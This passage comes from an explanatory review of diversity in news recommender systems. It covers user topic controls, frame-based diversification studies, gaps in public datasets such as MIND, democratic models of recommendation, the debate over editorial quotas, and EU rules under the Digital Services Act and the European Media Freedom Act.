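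A list can meet its target even with both labour stories at the bottom, where few people will see them. *RADio* (2022) proposes diversity measures that account for an article's rank, which would reveal this problem. Even a well-ordered list may have a limited effect if people reach most of their news in other ways, as they did in the app that Park audited. The publisher may then also need to change its headline sections.

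### Letting readers adjust the topics

Readers can correct their own feed if the site shows them its estimate of which topics they like. POPROX asks subscribers to rate their interest in 14 topics on a five-point scale and lets them change the ratings at any time. Higley and colleagues found no earlier research on news recommenders that used interests readers had declared in this way, although commercial services commonly ask for them. There is also no standard measure of how faithfully a system follows such ratings. The team judges this largely by reading the recommendations, a method it doesn't consider entirely satisfactory.

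Declared interests are also incomplete. Park compared the categories people had chosen with the three they opened most. On average, only 23% of the categories on either list appeared on both. A feed that strictly followed declared interests would therefore leave out much of what people read.

Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, tested a more detailed set of controls on 102 US voters in late 2021. Everyone rated 30 political articles in a session of about an hour. Half could only vote articles up or down, while the other half could also use sliders for 11 topics, such as taxes and immigration, to change how much coverage they got of each topic and how liberal or conservative it was.

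Some people used the sliders to get more moderate articles. Among those whose recommendations started moderately or very partisan, average partisanship fell by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 2 (extreme). But people who started with the least partisan articles moved slightly towards the extremes. The variety of political positions in the recommendations fell about as much for people with sliders (0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1) as for people without them (0.16). Many users moved their feeds from one side to the centre and then got mostly centrist articles.

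The study compared many small subgroups, so the differences between them are tentative, but the overall fall in variety is more reliable. Liu and colleagues found that people with sliders became more aware of how narrow their recommendations were, but didn't measure whether the sliders changed the range of topics. Controls therefore seem useful for giving readers information and choice, but a publisher can't count on readers to use them to broaden their own news.

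### When topics are too crude

A report on patient safety during a hospital strike and another on nurses' pay could both carry the label "labour". A program needs labels for frames or viewpoints to distinguish the two reports and ensure that it recommends both.

Dattawad and colleagues adjusted a recommender to favour frames that were missing from a reader's history. At the strongest setting, the average reader in their Brazilian data would have received 1.8 new frames, but the average Danish reader only 0.2. The Danish readers had already seen about 12 of the 15 frames, and the Brazilians about four. The change made the recommender worse at ranking the articles people had opened above those they hadn't. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its score fell from 0.78 to 0.67 in Brazil and from 0.61 to 0.56 in Denmark.

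Seeking new frames also changed the mix of news categories, so a reader who wants several perspectives on a strike could be shown articles about other subjects instead. Dattawad and colleagues suggest investigating whether a recommender can vary the frame while keeping the category the same. These findings come from past records, and the frame labels contained many errors.

*Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (2021) reports a live test with more than 2,000 users of Blendle, a Dutch news aggregator. Users whose recommendations were re-ranked for varied viewpoints behaved much like those whose recommendations were ranked only for relevance. The way the site presented articles also affected clicks, so a publisher that changes both the selection and the layout at once won't know which change affected clicks.

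*Constructing Political Coordinates* (2025) proposes a more targeted approach, which recommends articles on a topic that differ in political leaning from what the reader has recently read on it. This would suit readers whose politics vary by topic.

How this affects readers' attitudes is less clear. *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy* (Heitz, Lischka and colleagues, 2022) tested diverse recommendations in a purpose-built news app. Users found them about as useful as recommendations based on their preferences, and the diverse recommendations were associated with more tolerance of opposing views. *When Recommender Systems Select Political News* (Lischka, Heitz and colleagues, 2023) varied how visible political parties were in people's recommendations, but couldn't attribute differences in voting to that change.

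### What public data sets leave out

Researchers who want to build recommenders like these usually lack the right data. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) found 171 technical papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommender. Those papers used MIND, the Microsoft News data set, 98 times, far more than any other news data set.

The MIND dataset records which articles people saw and which they opened, so it suits a recommender that predicts clicks. It doesn't record the articles' viewpoints, styles or formats. It supplied links instead of full texts, and these had stopped working by May 2025, so researchers can no longer use them to identify the viewpoints. Only 30% of the articles are in the news category, and the rest cover subjects such as sport, food and lifestyle. All political news has the same broad label, which doesn't distinguish an interest in one party from an interest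 in another.

The collection also covers only six weeks in 2019. User identities reset after 24 hours, so it is almost impossible to study whether months of broader recommendations change someone's habits. None of the four main public collections covers a major election. That gap matters because, according to van Drunen and Vrijenhoek, other researchers working with *Ekstra Bladet* found that its recommenders led people to read more soft news during a Danish election.

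Competitions reinforce the emphasis on clicks. The organisers of a 2024 contest based on *Ekstra Bladet* data encouraged entrants to consider other values, but chose the winner by how well the programs predicted clicks. Entrants concentrated on accuracy.

Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek conclude that one better data set wouldn't be enough, because parties, social groups and public debates differ between countries and change over time. They want public support for several data sets. Their argument explains why research has progressed slowly, but it applies more to viewpoints than to topics. MIND's categories are good enough to test a limit on sports news, and a publisher with its own click records can test such a limit on its readers.

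### Which mix is right?

Natali Helberger, a scholar of information law, describes four democratic models for news recommenders. A *liberal* recommender serves readers' own interests and development, and a *participatory* one gives citizens what they need to take part in public life. A *deliberative* recommender presents competing views, and a *critical* one makes room for rarely heard voices. The table shows how the models might fill a feed during a national hospital strike.

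| Model | Possible selection for a sport fan | Labels the program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Mostly sport, with the strike if the reader follows it | Topics |
| Participatory | The strike, the budget and other major issues that everyone gets | Topics and public importance |
| Deliberative | The strike as seen by nurses, ministers and patients | Viewpoints |
| Critical | Reports featuring migrant nurses or agency cleaners | Whose voices appear |

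No single target can satisfy all four. Three articles with different views on the strike help the deliberative aim but leave less room for articles on the budget or the football. *Informfully Recommenders* (Heitz, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides free software for two of the models. One program gives all users a set of articles on shared key issues, and the other gives political parties equal exposure.

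Vrijenhoek and colleagues want a publisher to choose its democratic aim before choosing a measure of diversity. That would stop it from picking whichever score makes its feed look best, but it would still have to set numerical targets. Sun and colleagues used AP's daily output as their target, which follows the judgement of AP's editors but also copies any gaps in their coverage. If only 1% of a publisher's articles are about labour, a feed that matches its output will rarely show them. Giving every topic an equal share would go too far the other way, because weather would get as much space as politics.

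#### The objection to quotas

A critic can object that a quota replaces the reader's judgement with an editor's. Someone who has opened sport stories every day for a year has shown a clear preference, and an editor who inserts labour news overrides it.

Defenders of quotas can reply that a ranking based on clicks also reflects the site's choices, not only the reader's judgement. People can open only what the site shows them, and the experiment with environmental news showed that they open more of whatever it puts at the top. Readers also remain free to ignore the labour story if a quota includes it, but leaving it out takes that choice away.

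This reply works well against the claim that clicks reveal what people want, but it is much weaker when readers have stated their wishes directly. If someone has told a site not to show them politics, the layout of the page doesn't explain that choice. A publisher could reasonably keep one or two places for its editors, label them as such, and let the reader's settings govern the rest. This would override those settings far less than a strict target for all ten places.

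The case for quotas also depends on who sets them. People choose a newspaper partly for its editors' judgement, and they can switch to another. An aggregator that applied one quota to thousands of publishers would influence much more of the news and have less basis for judging what each community needs.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and why they matter. Platforms must also describe any options users have to change those parameters. If there are several ways to rank a feed, users must be able to switch between them easily. Small companies are generally exempt.

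Article 38 also requires the largest platforms, such as Facebook and Instagram, and the largest search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess someone's interests or behaviour. A feed without it may still lack diversity, because it could show everyone the most popular stories. That approach did slightly worse than light personalisation in *Aftenposten*'s test.

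These duties generally don't cover a newspaper's recommendations of its own articles, because the Act defines online platforms as services that publish material supplied by their users.

Most of the European Media Freedom Act has applied since August 2025. It requires EU countries to respect people's right to a plurality of editorially independent media, and to consider pluralism when they assess media mergers. From May 2027, people will also have a right to change the settings of devices and interfaces that control access to audio and video services. That will help someone rearrange the channels on a smart television, but it doesn't give them a right to adjust the topics in a news feed.

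Neither law sets rules for assigning category labels. If topics are among the main criteria in a platform's ranking, Article 27 requires the platform to disclose that, but not to tell a newspaper that its strike report was labelled politics or to correct the label. The largest platforms must also assess whether their systems, including recommenders, create serious risks to media pluralism. Widespread mislabelling of a subject could be relevant to that assessment, but the assessment gives a publisher no direct way to challenge an individual label.

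Researchers have somewhat better access to information. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets them obtain data from large platforms to study risks and the measures taken against them. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek think this could help researchers examine the data behind a platform's recommender, but that it probably doesn't allow them to use that data to build an alternative.

Human rights law gives governments a reason to support diversity and also limits how they can do so. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, states must create conditions in which people can receive diverse information. *Implications of AI-driven tools in the media for freedom of expression* (Helberger, Eskens and colleagues, 2019), a report for the Council of Europe, argues that the same article in principle protects the media's own use of AI tools, and that this protection comes with editorial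 duties. A government can therefore more easily justify paying for better data sets than telling a newspaper how many labour stories its recommender must show.
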